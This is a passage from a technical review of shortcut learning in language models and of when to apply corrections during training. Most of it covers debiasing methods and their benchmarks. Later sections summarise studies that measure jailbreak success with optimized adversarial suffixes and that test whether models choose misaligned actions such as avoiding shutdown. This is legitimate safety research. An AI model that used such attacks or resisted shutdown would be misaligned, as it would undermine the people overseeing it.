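Later researchers reported that retraining the last layer from scratch could help even on data as unbalanced as the original training set. If so, part of the model's reliance on the shortcut would be left over from the first round of training, and retraining the last layer would remove that part.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found little support for this. They varied the minority groups from 5 percent of the majority groups' size to equal size, in both the original training set and the data for the new layer. The new layer clearly improved on ordinary training only when its data were better balanced than the original data, and it made the model worse when its data were less balanced. When they left the balance of the standard datasets unchanged, a new last layer never gave a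 clear improvement, and on MNLI ordinary training beat every version they tried. They attribute the earlier gains to methods that balanced the data indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first model got wrong.

A last layer trained from scratch on the same data mixture, with the intended features already available, relies on the shortcut about as much as the old layer did. The mixture causes the reliance, and the order in which the old layer learned the features contributes little. This is evidence against a lasting effect of the early shortcut, at least in the last layer.

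Hill and colleagues also trained a new last layer on data with a given balance of groups and compared it with a whole network trained on data with the same balance from the start. Worst-group accuracies were similar, especially on CivilComments, so balancing the data late worked about as well for these tasks as balancing it early. Equal groups were not always best, since worst-group accuracy on MNLI fell as the groups approached equal size.

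Retraining the last layer leaves the shortcut in the rest of the network. In *Complexity Matters*, networks largely used separate neurons for the shortcut and the intended feature, and retraining mainly reduced the last layer's weights on the shortcut neurons. If the shortcut was right often enough, those neurons kept representing it long after the network had learned the intended feature.

The paper's simplified loss helps explain why. Let c be the intended feature's contribution to the score for the correct label and s the shortcut's. The total is c + s on examples that fit the shortcut and c − s on minority examples. When c is zero, the best value of s is ln(λ/(1 − λ)), or 2.9 for a shortcut that is right 95 percent of the time (λ = 0.95). As c grows, the best value falls towards half of that, about 1.5. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but minimizing its formula gives this value instead.)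 Once c is larger than s, the shortcut no longer determines the answer, but it can do so again on new examples in which the intended feature is hard to recognize.

Retraining only the last layer may not fully correct a shortcut in practice. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and concluded that it can raise accuracy in the worst-performing group but that the models remain susceptible to shortcuts. The method also requires a balanced dataset, so someone has to identify the shortcut and label examples for it.

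### When a shortcut does block learning

Kirichenko and colleagues came closest to testing blocking itself, because they also trained networks without pretraining. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the shortcut, and the bottom half showed the object that determined the label. The objects were other digits, clothing, or cars and trucks. The shortcut matched the label in 95, 99 or 100 percent of the training images.

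At 95 and 99 percent, a new last layer recovered the intended feature almost as well as if the network had trained without the shortcut, for all three kinds of object. At 100 percent, the original networks got every image wrong in the worst group. A new last layer still worked well for digits and clothing, but not for cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart. A likely explanation is that both features receive some gradient until the network fits the examples using the shortcut, which was enough time to learn the easier objects.

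Blocking in this experiment thus took two conditions together: the training data contained no minority examples, and the intended feature was much harder to learn than the shortcut. Other results suggest further conditions under which a delay can have the same effect as blocking:

- The minority examples are too few for a difficult feature. This is how Tu and colleagues explain the low scores on PAWS.
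- Training stops too early, as it does for HANS after three epochs on MNLI.
- The network is too small. In the analysis in *Complexity Matters*, neurons that have learned the shortcut no longer learn the intended feature, so a small network may have too few left. This is less likely in a large pretrained model.

A model can also keep following a shortcut because the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended feature does. Pezeshki and colleagues trained models on images of digits and deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape matched the label at most 75 percent of the time. Its colour matched the label in 80 to 90 percent of the training images but only 10 percent of the test images. Ordinary training led to 23.7 percent accuracy on the test images, even though the training set had plenty of images whose colour did not match the label. There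 was no reason to expect longer training to fix this, because many of those images had wrong labels that the shape did not explain either.

Spectral decoupling raised accuracy to 68.4 percent, with settings the researchers chose using the test data. The network had still learned the colour. When they removed the digits and left only the misleading colour, its accuracy was 9.4 percent, the same as after ordinary training. It did better on the complete images because it was less confident about colour, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour.

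MNLI does not meet the conditions for complete blocking because it contains minority examples for both negation and word overlap, and because BERT starts with many of the features it needs. A late correction is riskier for a dataset without any minority examples. A new last layer would be enough if pretraining had already supplied the intended feature, but in a case like the cars and trucks, the rest of the network would have to learn the feature from new data.

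## Using early training to find and correct shortcuts during fine-tuning

Balancing the data or retraining the last layer requires someone to know what the shortcut is. Several methods try to avoid this requirement by using a weak model, one that is small or has trained only briefly or on little data. If models learn shortcuts first, a weak model has learned mostly shortcuts. A shortcut can then probably solve the examples the weak model gets right, and the model's errors should include many of the minority examples. The final model should therefore learn less from the examples the weak model gets right and more from those it gets wrong.

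For models fine-tuned on MNLI, these methods raise accuracy on HANS by roughly 6 to 13 points. But a weak model also fails on mislabelled and unusual examples, and most of the methods reduce in-distribution accuracy somewhat.

### How well a weak model separates the examples

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, tested the underlying assumption with a planted clue. In 30 percent of the MNLI examples, they put a digit standing for one of the three labels before the hypothesis. The digit matched the correct label in 60 to 90 percent of these examples, depending on the version. Early in fine-tuning, BERT's accuracy reached 100 percent on a test set in which the digit was always right and fell to almost zero on one in which it was always wrong. A checkpoint from that stage would be excellent at detecting minority examples.

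Weak models separate natural shortcuts less cleanly. The researchers also trained ten copies of BERT on small random samples of ordinary MNLI examples. These weak models correctly classified 72 to 77 percent of the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve, and 48 to 50 percent of the others. Guessing would get 33 percent. Any method that relies on a weak model's answers will therefore treat about half of the examples with no usable clue in the hypothesis as shortcut examples.

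### Smoothing the teacher's answers

Du and colleagues call their method LTGR (Long-Tailed distribution Guided Regularizer). They train one model in the ordinary way and use it as a teacher for a second model of the same design, the student.

1. Train the teacher for six epochs and save a checkpoint after the first.
2. Give each training example a score u, which is 1 if either of the two words with the highest attributions belongs to the LMI head and 0 otherwise.
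3. Give it a second score v. If the checkpoint and the final teacher predict the same label, v is the cosine similarity of their attributions, which is 1 when the words have the same relative importance in both. If the labels differ, v is 0.
4. Add u and v and rescale the sum to between 0 and 1. The result, b, is the example's shortcut score.
5. Smooth the teacher's probabilities p by raising each to the power 1 − b and dividing by the total: sⱼ = pⱼ^(1−b) / Σₖ pₖ^(1−b).
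6. Train the student on 0.2 · H(y, q) + 0.8 · H(s, q), where H is the cross-entropy, y the correct label and q the student's probabilities. Then discard the teacher.

Suppose the teacher gives the three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and b is 0.5. The square roots are 0.949, 0.265 and 0.173, and dividing by their sum gives 0.684, 0.191 and 0.125. If the first label is correct, the two parts of the loss together train the student towards 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. The student still learns the right answer to a shortcut example, but the loss lowers its confidence if it gives the correct label more than 0.75. With b = 0 the target for the correct label would be 0.92, and with b = 1 it would be 0.47.

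The smoothing is weaker when the teacher assigns a probability close to 1. At b = 0.5, a teacher probability of 0.999 falls only to about 0.96. Strong shortcuts are likely to produce such high teacher probabilities, so b has to be close to 1 for the method to have much effect on them.

Du and colleagues compared LTGR with three methods that use a separate model trained to rely on shortcuts. Let p_b be the probability this model gives to the correct label.

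- Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by 1 − p_b.
- Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, rescales them to add up to 1 and computes the loss on the result. The main model then has to learn only what the other one gets wrong.
- Reordering leaves the loss alone and presents the examples in descending order of p_b, so that those with the strongest shortcuts come first.

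For example, a main model might give each of two labels a probability of 0.5 (p = 0.5). Under reweighting, an example with p_b = 0.9 then pulls on the model with strength 0.05, and a minority example with p_b = 0.1 pulls with strength 0.45. Under product of experts, the strengths are 0.1 and 0.9. Both methods make the minority example pull nine times as hard as the other, whereas in ordinary training they would pull equally.

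The table gives the accuracies for BERT-base in percent, averaged over three runs. The last three rows are variants of LTGR.

| | MNLI | MNLI hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.20 | 75.38 | 52.17 |
| Reweighting | 83.54 | 76.83 | 57.30 |
| Product of experts | 82.19 | 77.08 | 58.57 |
| Reordering | 81.03 | 76.97 | 56.39 |
| LTGR | 84.39 | 77.12 | 58.03 |
| LTGR, u only | 84.28 | 76.56 | 57.12 |
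| LTGR, v only | 84.35 | 76.51 | 56.39 |
| LTGR, scores assigned at random | 84.18 | 73.66 | 55.28 |

LTGR has the advantage of not lowering ordinary MNLI accuracy. It matches product of experts on the hard set and does slightly worse on HANS. With DistilBERT, however, product of experts and reordering both outperform LTGR on the hard set.

### What the random scores reveal

For the last row of the table, Du and colleagues shuffled the shortcut scores among the training examples, so the scores no longer indicated which examples had shortcuts. Accuracy on HANS still rose by 3.1 points, about half of LTGR's 5.9-point gain. This smaller gain must come from something other than finding shortcuts, such as learning from a teacher or from less confident targets.

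Lower confidence could plausibly help on HANS. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) found that an ordinarily trained BERT can tell many entailments in HANS from non-entailments, but only if the threshold for answering "entailment" is set far above 0.5. Part of an improvement on HANS can therefore come from correcting overconfidence rather than from comparing the two sentences better.

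The hard set gives clearer support for the scores. LTGR raised accuracy there by 1.7 points, while the shuffled scores lowered it by 1.7. Using u alone raised it by 1.2, which is some evidence that the head test finds a real signal, even though its 51 percent match rate on MNLI could be close to chance. The evidence for v has the weakness described earlier, that an easy example can have a stable prediction without any shortcut.

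LTGR helped only partly against the planted quotation mark, which had made DistilBERT answer "entailment" every time. With LTGR, DistilBERT got 30 percent of the contradictions and 18 percent of the neutral pairs right. The targets for the marked training examples still favour entailment however high the shortcut score, and hardly any minority examples contradict them, which may explain the limited improvement.

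### A shallow model trained on little data

LTGR takes its early model from the end of the first epoch. Utama and colleagues found that a model can be taken too early. After BERT had seen 5,000 MNLI examples once, it gave most of its predictions a probability of only about 0.4, little more than a guess. Reweighting with such a model would have almost no effect because the weights would be similar. An example with p_b = 0.4 would get a weight of 0.6, and one with p_b = 0.3 would get 0.7.

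They therefore trained a copy of BERT, which they call the shallow model, on 2,000 examples for three epochs. Repeating the examples made the model confident, while the small sample kept it from learning much beyond surface patterns. They chose settings that gave about 60 to 70 percent accuracy on the remaining training examples and confidence above 0.9 in more than 90 percent of predictions. Both checks need only the training data. For the easier Quora question pairs, 500 examples and four epochs were enough.

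The shallow model then supplied p_b for three existing methods. Confidence regularization (the third row below) smooths a teacher's probabilities more when p_b is higher, then trains a student on them. LTGR has the same form but uses a different score.

| | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5 | 61.5 |
| Reweighting | 81.4 | 68.6 |
| Confidence regularization | 83.9 | 67.7 |
| Product of experts | 80.7 | 68.5 |

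These HANS scores are close to the 67.9 to 69.2 percent that the same methods reached with a model designed to detect word overlap. The shallow model thus did nearly as well, although it was not designed to detect a particular shortcut. With confidence regularization, using the shallow model also raised accuracy on four other inference datasets by an average of 1.1 points, while using the word-overlap model lowered accuracy on two of them.

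Reweighting and product of experts lost three to four points of accuracy on MNLI, probably because they reduced the influence of so many examples. Utama and colleagues tried to recover some of that accuracy by gradually flattening the shallow model's probabilities, so that all examples counted more equally towards the end of training. Moderate flattening raised the MNLI accuracy of product of experts by 1.2 points but lowered its HANS accuracy by 1.7.

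When the example weights were flattened completely in a reweighting experiment on the Quora data, accuracy on PAWS fell back to that of ordinary training. A model that has avoided a shortcut for most of its training can evidently still pick it up when the shortcut examples regain their full weight.

"Early" can also refer to a model's layers. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) built the shortcut model from the main model's shallow representations and trained both at once. They report competitive out-of-distribution results on three tasks, and clearly better results than other methods on two of them.

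### Examples that simple models forget

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues track a weak model throughout its training. They call an example forgettable if the model gets it right at some point and wrong later, or never gets it right. Their weak model averages the word vectors of each sentence, so it ignores word order. They trained it on MNLI for five epochs and recorded after each one which examples it got right. Of the 392,703 training examples, 63,390 were forgettable.

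Many of these examples go against known shortcuts. In the full training set, 31.5 percent of the contradictions contain a word such as "not" or "never", compared with 10.4 percent of the other examples. Among the forgettable examples, the figures are 9.9 and 11.5 percent, so negation is no longer linked to contradiction.

The correction comes late, after BERT has been fine-tuned on all the data for three epochs. The researchers then fine-tuned it on only the forgettable examples for three more epochs, at a lower learning rate. HANS accuracy rose from 62.9 to 70.5 percent, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4 to 83.1. When they used 63,390 random examples in the second stage instead, HANS accuracy was only 63.6 percent, so the extra training does not explain the gain.

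A weaker model was better than BERT at identifying minority examples for the second stage. BERT forgot only 17,748 examples, and using those in the second stage gave 68.9 percent on HANS. An equally small sample of the simple model's forgettable examples still worked better, so the smaller number does not fully explain the difference. A model as capable as BERT learns or memorizes many minority examples, so the examples it forgets may include more with ambiguous or wrong labels.

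Training on the forgettable examples alone supports this suspicion. A BERT model fine-tuned on only its 17,748 forgettable examples reached 49.6 percent on MNLI and 37.9 percent on HANS. With the same number of randomly chosen examples, it reached 74.7 percent on MNLI and 50.8 percent on HANS. The forgettable examples are useful for correcting a trained model but work poorly as the only training data.

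The method also corrects only shortcuts that the weak model uses. The second stage did not improve results on the MNLI hard subset when the examples came from the simple two-sentence model. The researchers then trained a small network on hypotheses alone and used the examples it forgot, which raised accuracy on the hard subset from 76.5 to 78.0 percent. But they had to know that the clues were in the hypotheses to choose that network.

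### Giving more weight to early errors

*Learning from Failure*, by Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), trains the weak model and the final model side by side. The weak model's loss on an example is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 95 percent of its cross-entropy gradient, and one with p = 0.1 keeps 32 percent. The weak model therefore puts relatively more weight on examples it already gets right, which strengthens any shortcut it has picked up.

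The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy but multiplies the loss on each example by

L₁ / (L₁ + L₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are the two networks' cross-entropy losses on that example. Suppose the second network gives the correct label a probability of 0.5. If the first gives it 0.95, the weight is 0.07. If the first gives it 0.1, the weight is 0.77.

Nam and colleagues tested this on images. In one dataset of coloured digits, the colour matched the digit in 99.5 percent of the training images. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, the method raised accuracy from 35.3 to 63.4 percent. They also found that a misleading correlation did harm only when the misleading feature was easier to learn than the intended one. When the task was to name the colour and the digit was the potential shortcut, an ordinary network still scored almost 100 percent. The method would probably miss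 shortcuts that models learn late.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) separate the two stages in *Just Train Twice*. For MNLI, they trained BERT for two epochs, collected the training examples it got wrong, and trained a second BERT on a dataset in which each of those examples appeared six times. They compared the results with Learning from Failure and with group DRO, which requires knowing the group of every training example. As before, the shortcuts are negation words in MNLI and mentions of demographic groups in CivilComments.

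| | MNLI, worst group | MNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.9% | 82.4% | 57.4% | 92.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 70.2% | 80.8% | 58.8% | 92.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 72.6% | 78.6% | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 77.7% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 88.9% |

Just Train Twice achieved about half of group DRO's improvement on MNLI and lost almost four points of average accuracy. On CivilComments, it nearly matched group DRO.

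### What else the errors contain

Liu and colleagues used group labels to check which examples the first model got wrong. In MNLI, the worst group consists of neutral pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, and it makes up 1.0 percent of the training data. The first model got 67 percent of this group wrong, but those examples were only 2.2 percent of its errors.

These figures imply that the first model got about 30 percent of the training set wrong. After the sixfold repetition, its errors make up about 72 percent of the data for the second model, but the worst group's share rises only from 1.0 to 1.7 percent. Most of the extra weight goes to examples outside that group. Some may contradict other shortcuts, while others may be difficult or mislabelled, which could explain the loss in average accuracy.

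On CivilComments, the first model mainly failed on the rarer label. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common among its errors as in the training data, whichever demographic group they mentioned. Non-toxic comments that mentioned such groups were less than a tenth as common there as in the training data. Yet these are minority examples, because the shortcut would label a non-toxic comment that mentions Muslims, for example, as toxic. Most of the improvement on this dataset therefore probably comes from balancing the two labels. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels alone gives a worst-group accuracy comparable to that of group DRO.

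Mislabelled examples are harder to separate from minority examples, because a model that follows the usual patterns will confidently predict something other than the given label for both. In Learning from Failure, if both networks give a wrong label a probability of 0.05, the example gets a weight of 0.5, about seven times that of the shortcut example above. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' second stage raised accuracy on PAWS from 34.5 to 48.8 percent but lowered it on the Quora test set from 90.9 to 89.0 percent, and they attribute some of that drop to noisy labels in the Quora data.

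### Choosing when to stop the weak model

If the weak model trains for too long, it no longer gets the minority examples wrong, but if it stops too soon, its errors are close to random. For the photographs of birds on land and water backgrounds, Liu and colleagues found it best to stop between 40 and 60 epochs. For MNLI, they considered only one or two epochs because its training set is far larger.

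They chose the stopping point and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 62.5 percent on the bird photographs and from 81.1 to 40.6 percent on the celebrity photographs. Both results are worse than ordinary training achieved with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy. The same change reduced worst-group accuracy even more for Learning from Failure.

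The validation set can be small. On the bird photographs, 119 labelled examples worked as well as the full set of about 1,200. But labelling even 119 examples by group requires knowing the shortcut, and these methods were meant to work without that knowledge. Utama and colleagues avoid the problem with rules based on the shallow model's accuracy and confidence. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues avoid part of it, because their definition of a forgettable example has no threshold. When they instead selected the examples with the highest final loss, they needed a threshold, and finding the best one would have required out-of-distribution data.

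Liu and colleagues also tried updating the list of errors while the second model trained. On the bird photographs, updating it every 10 epochs lowered worst-group accuracy to 77.1 percent, and updating it every 20 epochs lowered it to 72.1 percent, but updating it every 30 or 50 epochs did no harm. They do not know why a fixed list works better. One possibility is that the second model's errors change as it learns, so frequent updates keep moving the extra weight from one group to another.

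### Mixing examples and masking words

Two methods from 2025 still use a weak model to find shortcut examples, but they change the inputs or internal representations of those examples instead of their weight.

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, mix examples inside the model. They first train TinyBERT, a much smaller version of BERT, and count the examples it gets wrong as minority examples. Whenever the main model processes one of the other examples, they draw a random minority example with the same label and combine the two representations:

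z = (1 − λ) · z(shortcut example) + λ · z(minority example),

with λ drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. The model then has to predict the shared label from z. In a non-entailment with little word overlap, for instance, mixing in one with high overlap makes overlap less useful as a clue. Mixing in the opposite direction, from shortcut examples into minority examples, gave worse results on HANS.

HANS accuracy rose from 62.4 to 75.6 percent, while MNLI accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.6. In the same comparison, Just Train Twice reached 71.8 percent on HANS and group DRO reached 72.5. The choice of weak model made little difference. HANS accuracy stayed between 74.8 and 75.6 percent across six alternative weak models, one of which used the main model's own errors after two epochs.

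Korakakis and colleagues also measured how easily a classifier could recover the shortcuts from the models' representations. Several older methods, including confidence regularization and Just Train Twice, made word overlap easier to recover than ordinary training did. Interpolation left it about as easy to recover as before. A model can therefore improve on HANS while its representations encode the shortcut more clearly, which matters if someone later fine-tunes it for another task.

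One of their results needs checking. They made 5 percent of the training labels wrong and report that interpolation did best, with 63.9 percent on HANS, while Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training. But the reported accuracy of ordinary training fell from 84.9 to 41.8 percent on MNLI, and from 85.2 to 44.3 percent on CivilComments, where guessing between the two labels would give 50 percent. So few wrong labels should not lower accuracy that much, which makes the comparison weak evidence about which method tolerates noise.

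The other method, from *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, including Du, 2025), works on individual words. Like LTGR, it uses integrated gradients. It applies them to a fully trained BERT to find the three words with the highest attributions in each example. A small classifier, trained for one epoch on 2,000 examples, then predicts the label from those words alone. The more confident the classifier is, the more likely the method is to mask the words. The final model trains on the labels, with an additional loss that penalizes differences between its predictions for the original and masked versions.

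This raised HANS accuracy from 62.4 to 68.6 percent and accuracy on the MNLI hard subset from 77.0 to 78.8 percent, without lowering accuracy on MNLI itself. Masking the words in every example, regardless of the classifier's confidence, gave slightly smaller gains and lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.6 points.

Li and colleagues report that the small classifier was right 97 percent of the time using three words from each MNLI example. They selected those words using the correct label and a model trained on the same data, so the high accuracy is less surprising and may not mean that three words are enough to solve almost any example. The selected words may also be legitimate evidence for the label, such as "excellent" in a film review, so the researchers mask them only some of the time.

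### Tests on larger models

Most of this evidence comes from BERT-base. Du and colleagues tested LTGR only on BERT-base and DistilBERT. Li and colleagues tested DBR only on BERT-base and left the decoders Llama 2 and Mistral to future work. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues included larger models. The large version of XLNet, another pretrained model, improved from 76.1 percent on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning to 83.1 percent after the second stage.

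Korakakis and colleagues tested the largest models, with up to 3 billion parameters. Interpolation raised HANS accuracy from 78.9 to 84.5 percent for T5-3B, and from 70.8 to 77.4 percent for the large version of GPT-2, a decoder. These gains are about half the 13 points for BERT-base, though the larger models started from higher scores. None of these papers tests its method on a current large language model. Sun and Troitskii tested their correction on instruction-tuned models, but it does not use early training.

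The main uncertainty about current models is whether their early answers still reveal shortcuts. If a large decoder can already compare two sentences before fine-tuning, it will get many examples right early without using a shortcut, and the examples it gets wrong early may be mostly ambiguous or mislabelled, as BERT's forgettable examples seem to be. A much smaller model could still be used to detect shortcuts, but it would find the ones that small models use, which may differ from those of the large model.

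## Experiments on when to intervene

The best time to intervene depends on what the intervention is meant to change and how training continues afterwards. To measure the effect of timing, researchers must apply the same intervention at different points in training and keep everything else equal. Existing methods for reducing shortcut learning differ in more than timing. LTGR, for example, acts throughout the training of a second model, while last-layer retraining acts after training and changes only one layer, so a difference in their results may not come from timing.

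Few experiments vary when an intervention starts, and most of those concern safety or general abilities. The most direct test on a shortcut used a model that answers questions about videos. Other experiments vary when an intervention ends, which shows whether an early correction lasts.

### Safety data during pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They wanted the models to comply less often with harmful requests, so the experiment does not concern shortcuts. They changed the training data in three ways:

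- Another language model rewrote harmful passages so that the text explains why the content is dangerous.
- The most harmful passages became conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and receives a refusal.
- A special tag appeared at random positions in harmful passages, so that the model would learn to predict the tag near such text.

The models received the safety data from the start, after 20 percent of the tokens, after 60 percent, or never. Until then, they were trained only on text classed as safe. The model that never received the safety data was therefore trained on no harmful material, not even in rewritten form.

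The best time to start intervening depended on decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. Standard decoding in this study draws each token from the ten most likely. The alternative, SafeBeam, extends ten candidate continuations at once and discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag, according to the model. The table shows which starting time made the models safest.

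| Test | Standard decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematical problems | about 20% | 0% |
| Under attack with optimized suffixes | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The paper plots the attack success rates but does not list the numbers, so the order of the start times is clearer than the size of the differences. For the third test, the main text gives 20 percent as the best start for standard decoding, while the graph's caption recommends 0 or 20 percent.

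In the last test, Sam and colleagues added a string of characters to each request, optimized over 500 steps to make the model begin its answer with "Sure". SafeBeam worked better after a delayed start in this test, so an early start was not always best even for this kind of decoding. Under standard decoding, the pretrained model that never received safety data was the least safe, probably because it had no examples of how to deal with harmful content.

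The model's internal representations separated safe and harmful text most cleanly when it had seen tagged data from the beginning of training. Sam and colleagues measured this with a linear classifier trained on the last layer's representations of 500 safe and 500 harmful passages. The finding fits the SafeBeam results, because SafeBeam works only if the tag's probability reliably indicates harmful text.

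Delaying the safety data slightly lowered accuracy on general benchmarks. Average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 37.2 percent when the safety data started at 0 percent of training, 36.7 when it started at 20 percent, 35.6 when it started at 60 percent, and 36.1 without any safety data. More than half of the drop from 37.2 to 35.6 percent comes from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, on which accuracy fell from 12.7 to 5.8 percent. The rewritten passages keep much of the factual content of the originals, so a model that receives them late probably has less time to learn those facts.

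The main problem with the design is that an earlier start also means more safety data. The phase that includes such data lasts 600 billion tokens when it starts at 0 percent, 480 billion at 20 percent and 240 billion at 60 percent. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety data, so the timing must matter too. Their result does show that more safety data is not always better under standard decoding. But an intermediate amount could still be best regardless of when the model receives it. The reply is weaker for SafeBeam, because the model with the most safety data was the safest in three of the four tests.

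Giving every model the same number of safety tokens would separate the two explanations. Repeating the pretraining runs would also help, because the error bands for standard decoding appear to reflect five rounds of sampling answers, which do not show how much the results would vary between models pretrained in the same way.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general language first, and that safety data introduced too early may teach it shallow rules that later fine-tuning easily removes. They did not test this explanation.

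### Other additions to the pretraining data

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) comes closer to separating timing from amount. In midtraining, developers add specialized data before pretraining ends. The researchers started this phase at points between 12 and 105 billion tokens and made specialized data 10 to 80 percent of the mixture. When the specialized data was code, starting early gave the largest gains. Results got worse as the start moved from 42 to 63 to 84 billion tokens and the share of code rose from 10 to 20 to 30 percent.

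A lack of code cannot explain this decline if the runs were equally long. One of the start points was at 105 billion tokens, so the runs must have been longer than that, and in any such run the last schedule contains more code than the first. If training ended at 120 billion tokens, for example, the model would train on 7.8 billion tokens of code under the first schedule and 10.8 billion under the last. The researchers suggest that a model late in pretraining may no longer adapt well to a large share of new data.

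This differs from Wang and colleagues' finding that extra examples help most shortly before a model would learn them anyway. Models learn many code tokens late, but those tokens may depend on simpler code patterns that an early start helps the model learn.

*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) also found that intervening early worked better. The researchers trained models on abstract data, called STACK, before, during or after pretraining on natural language, then fine-tuned them to answer questions. Training on STACK first gave the largest average improvement over language pretraining alone, and inserting it during language pretraining gave a smaller one. Adding it afterwards gave no average improvement, even with the best learning rate tested. Repeating the STACK phase at 25, 50 and 75 percent of language pretraining had mixed effects.

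However, an intervention that starts late can still change how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of general text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They added artificial documents about AI systems that act well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 percent of the data. They tested whether the model chose a well-behaved or a misaligned action for an AI assistant, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown.

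Adding the documents in both phases reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent. On questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the share fell from 40 to 6 percent. Adding them only during midtraining, the last 10 percent of the process, gave most of the benefit. This may be because the models already understood the situations and only needed to learn which action an AI assistant would take. Learning to write code or reason in several steps probably takes longer.

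The effect also persisted after later training. After identical fine-tuning, and with a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on the documents in both phases made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. None of these three studies tested whether a model relies on shortcuts.

### Suppressing an early attention pattern

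In an older experiment on BERT, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023, *Sudden Drops in the Loss*) tested whether a simple pattern learned early gets in the way of other learning. They pretrained the model from scratch and tracked its attention heads. During a steep fall in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, some heads abruptly began to attend to grammatically related words. For instance, when the model has to predict a noun, such a head may attend to the verb that takes that noun as its object. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at judging complex grammar.

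This pattern is not a shortcut, because BERT needs it to handle grammar well. But it is simple, and learning it might displace other useful strategies. To test this, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ γ(i, j).

Here γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the grammatically linked words i and j, and the sum runs over all such pairs. A positive λ suppresses the pattern and a negative one promotes it. When the researchers suppressed it, they began at the start of training and either continued throughout or stopped at a certain step.

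The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned the model, and BLiMP tests whether it prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

| Intervention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppression for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Suppression throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
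| Promotion throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

The gain from brief suppression is weak evidence. Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss of the durations they tried, which biases a comparison of losses in its favour. The advantage was also no longer significant after longer training.

Ending the suppression at the wrong time was more clearly harmful. While the penalty suppressed the attention pattern, the loss had another early drop around step 6,000, which the researchers attribute to an alternative strategy. When they lifted the penalty well before this drop, the attention pattern appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. Lifting it during the drop produced the worst models on every measure. Lifting it later did less damage to overall quality, but the attention pattern no longer emerged in its usual abrupt way.

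Longer suppression also leaves less time for ordinary training, which could have explained these differences. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the models again 50,000 steps after lifting the penalty in each, and found the same results.

### A penalty during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and receives a reward for good ones. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, used this method to train Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer questions about videos. The shortcut in this task is to answer without using what happens in the video.

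Xu measured this as the share of questions on which the model's answer stays the same after the frames of each video are shuffled. Random guessing among the five options would score about 0.2, and a score of 1 means that the order of the frames never affects the answer.

A model that uses the video can also score high. Shuffling leaves each frame unchanged, so the model should still give the same answer to questions that a single frame can answer. Changes in the score are more informative than its level, which was already 0.75 to 0.78 near the start of training.

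Without a penalty, the score stayed in that range until about step 16, then rose sharply over about eight steps and leveled off at about 0.91. The rise came at the same point in a second run with a different random seed. The shortcut therefore formed after the first updates, which left a short period to intervene before it did.

To discourage the shortcut, Xu changed the reward to

r = 0.9·a + 0.1·f − λ·h.

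Here a is 1 if the answer is correct, f is 1 if it is in the required format, and h is 1 if it is correct and stays the same when the frames are shuffled. Each is otherwise 0. Xu took checkpoints from before, during and after the rise in the score and trained each for 50 more steps with λ = 1.

| Start of the penalty | Score without a penalty at that stage | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
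| Before the rise | 0.75–0.78 | 0.60 at the end |
| During the rise | between 0.78 and 0.91 | fell to about 0.74–0.78 |
| After the rise | about 0.91 | about 0.78–0.88 throughout |

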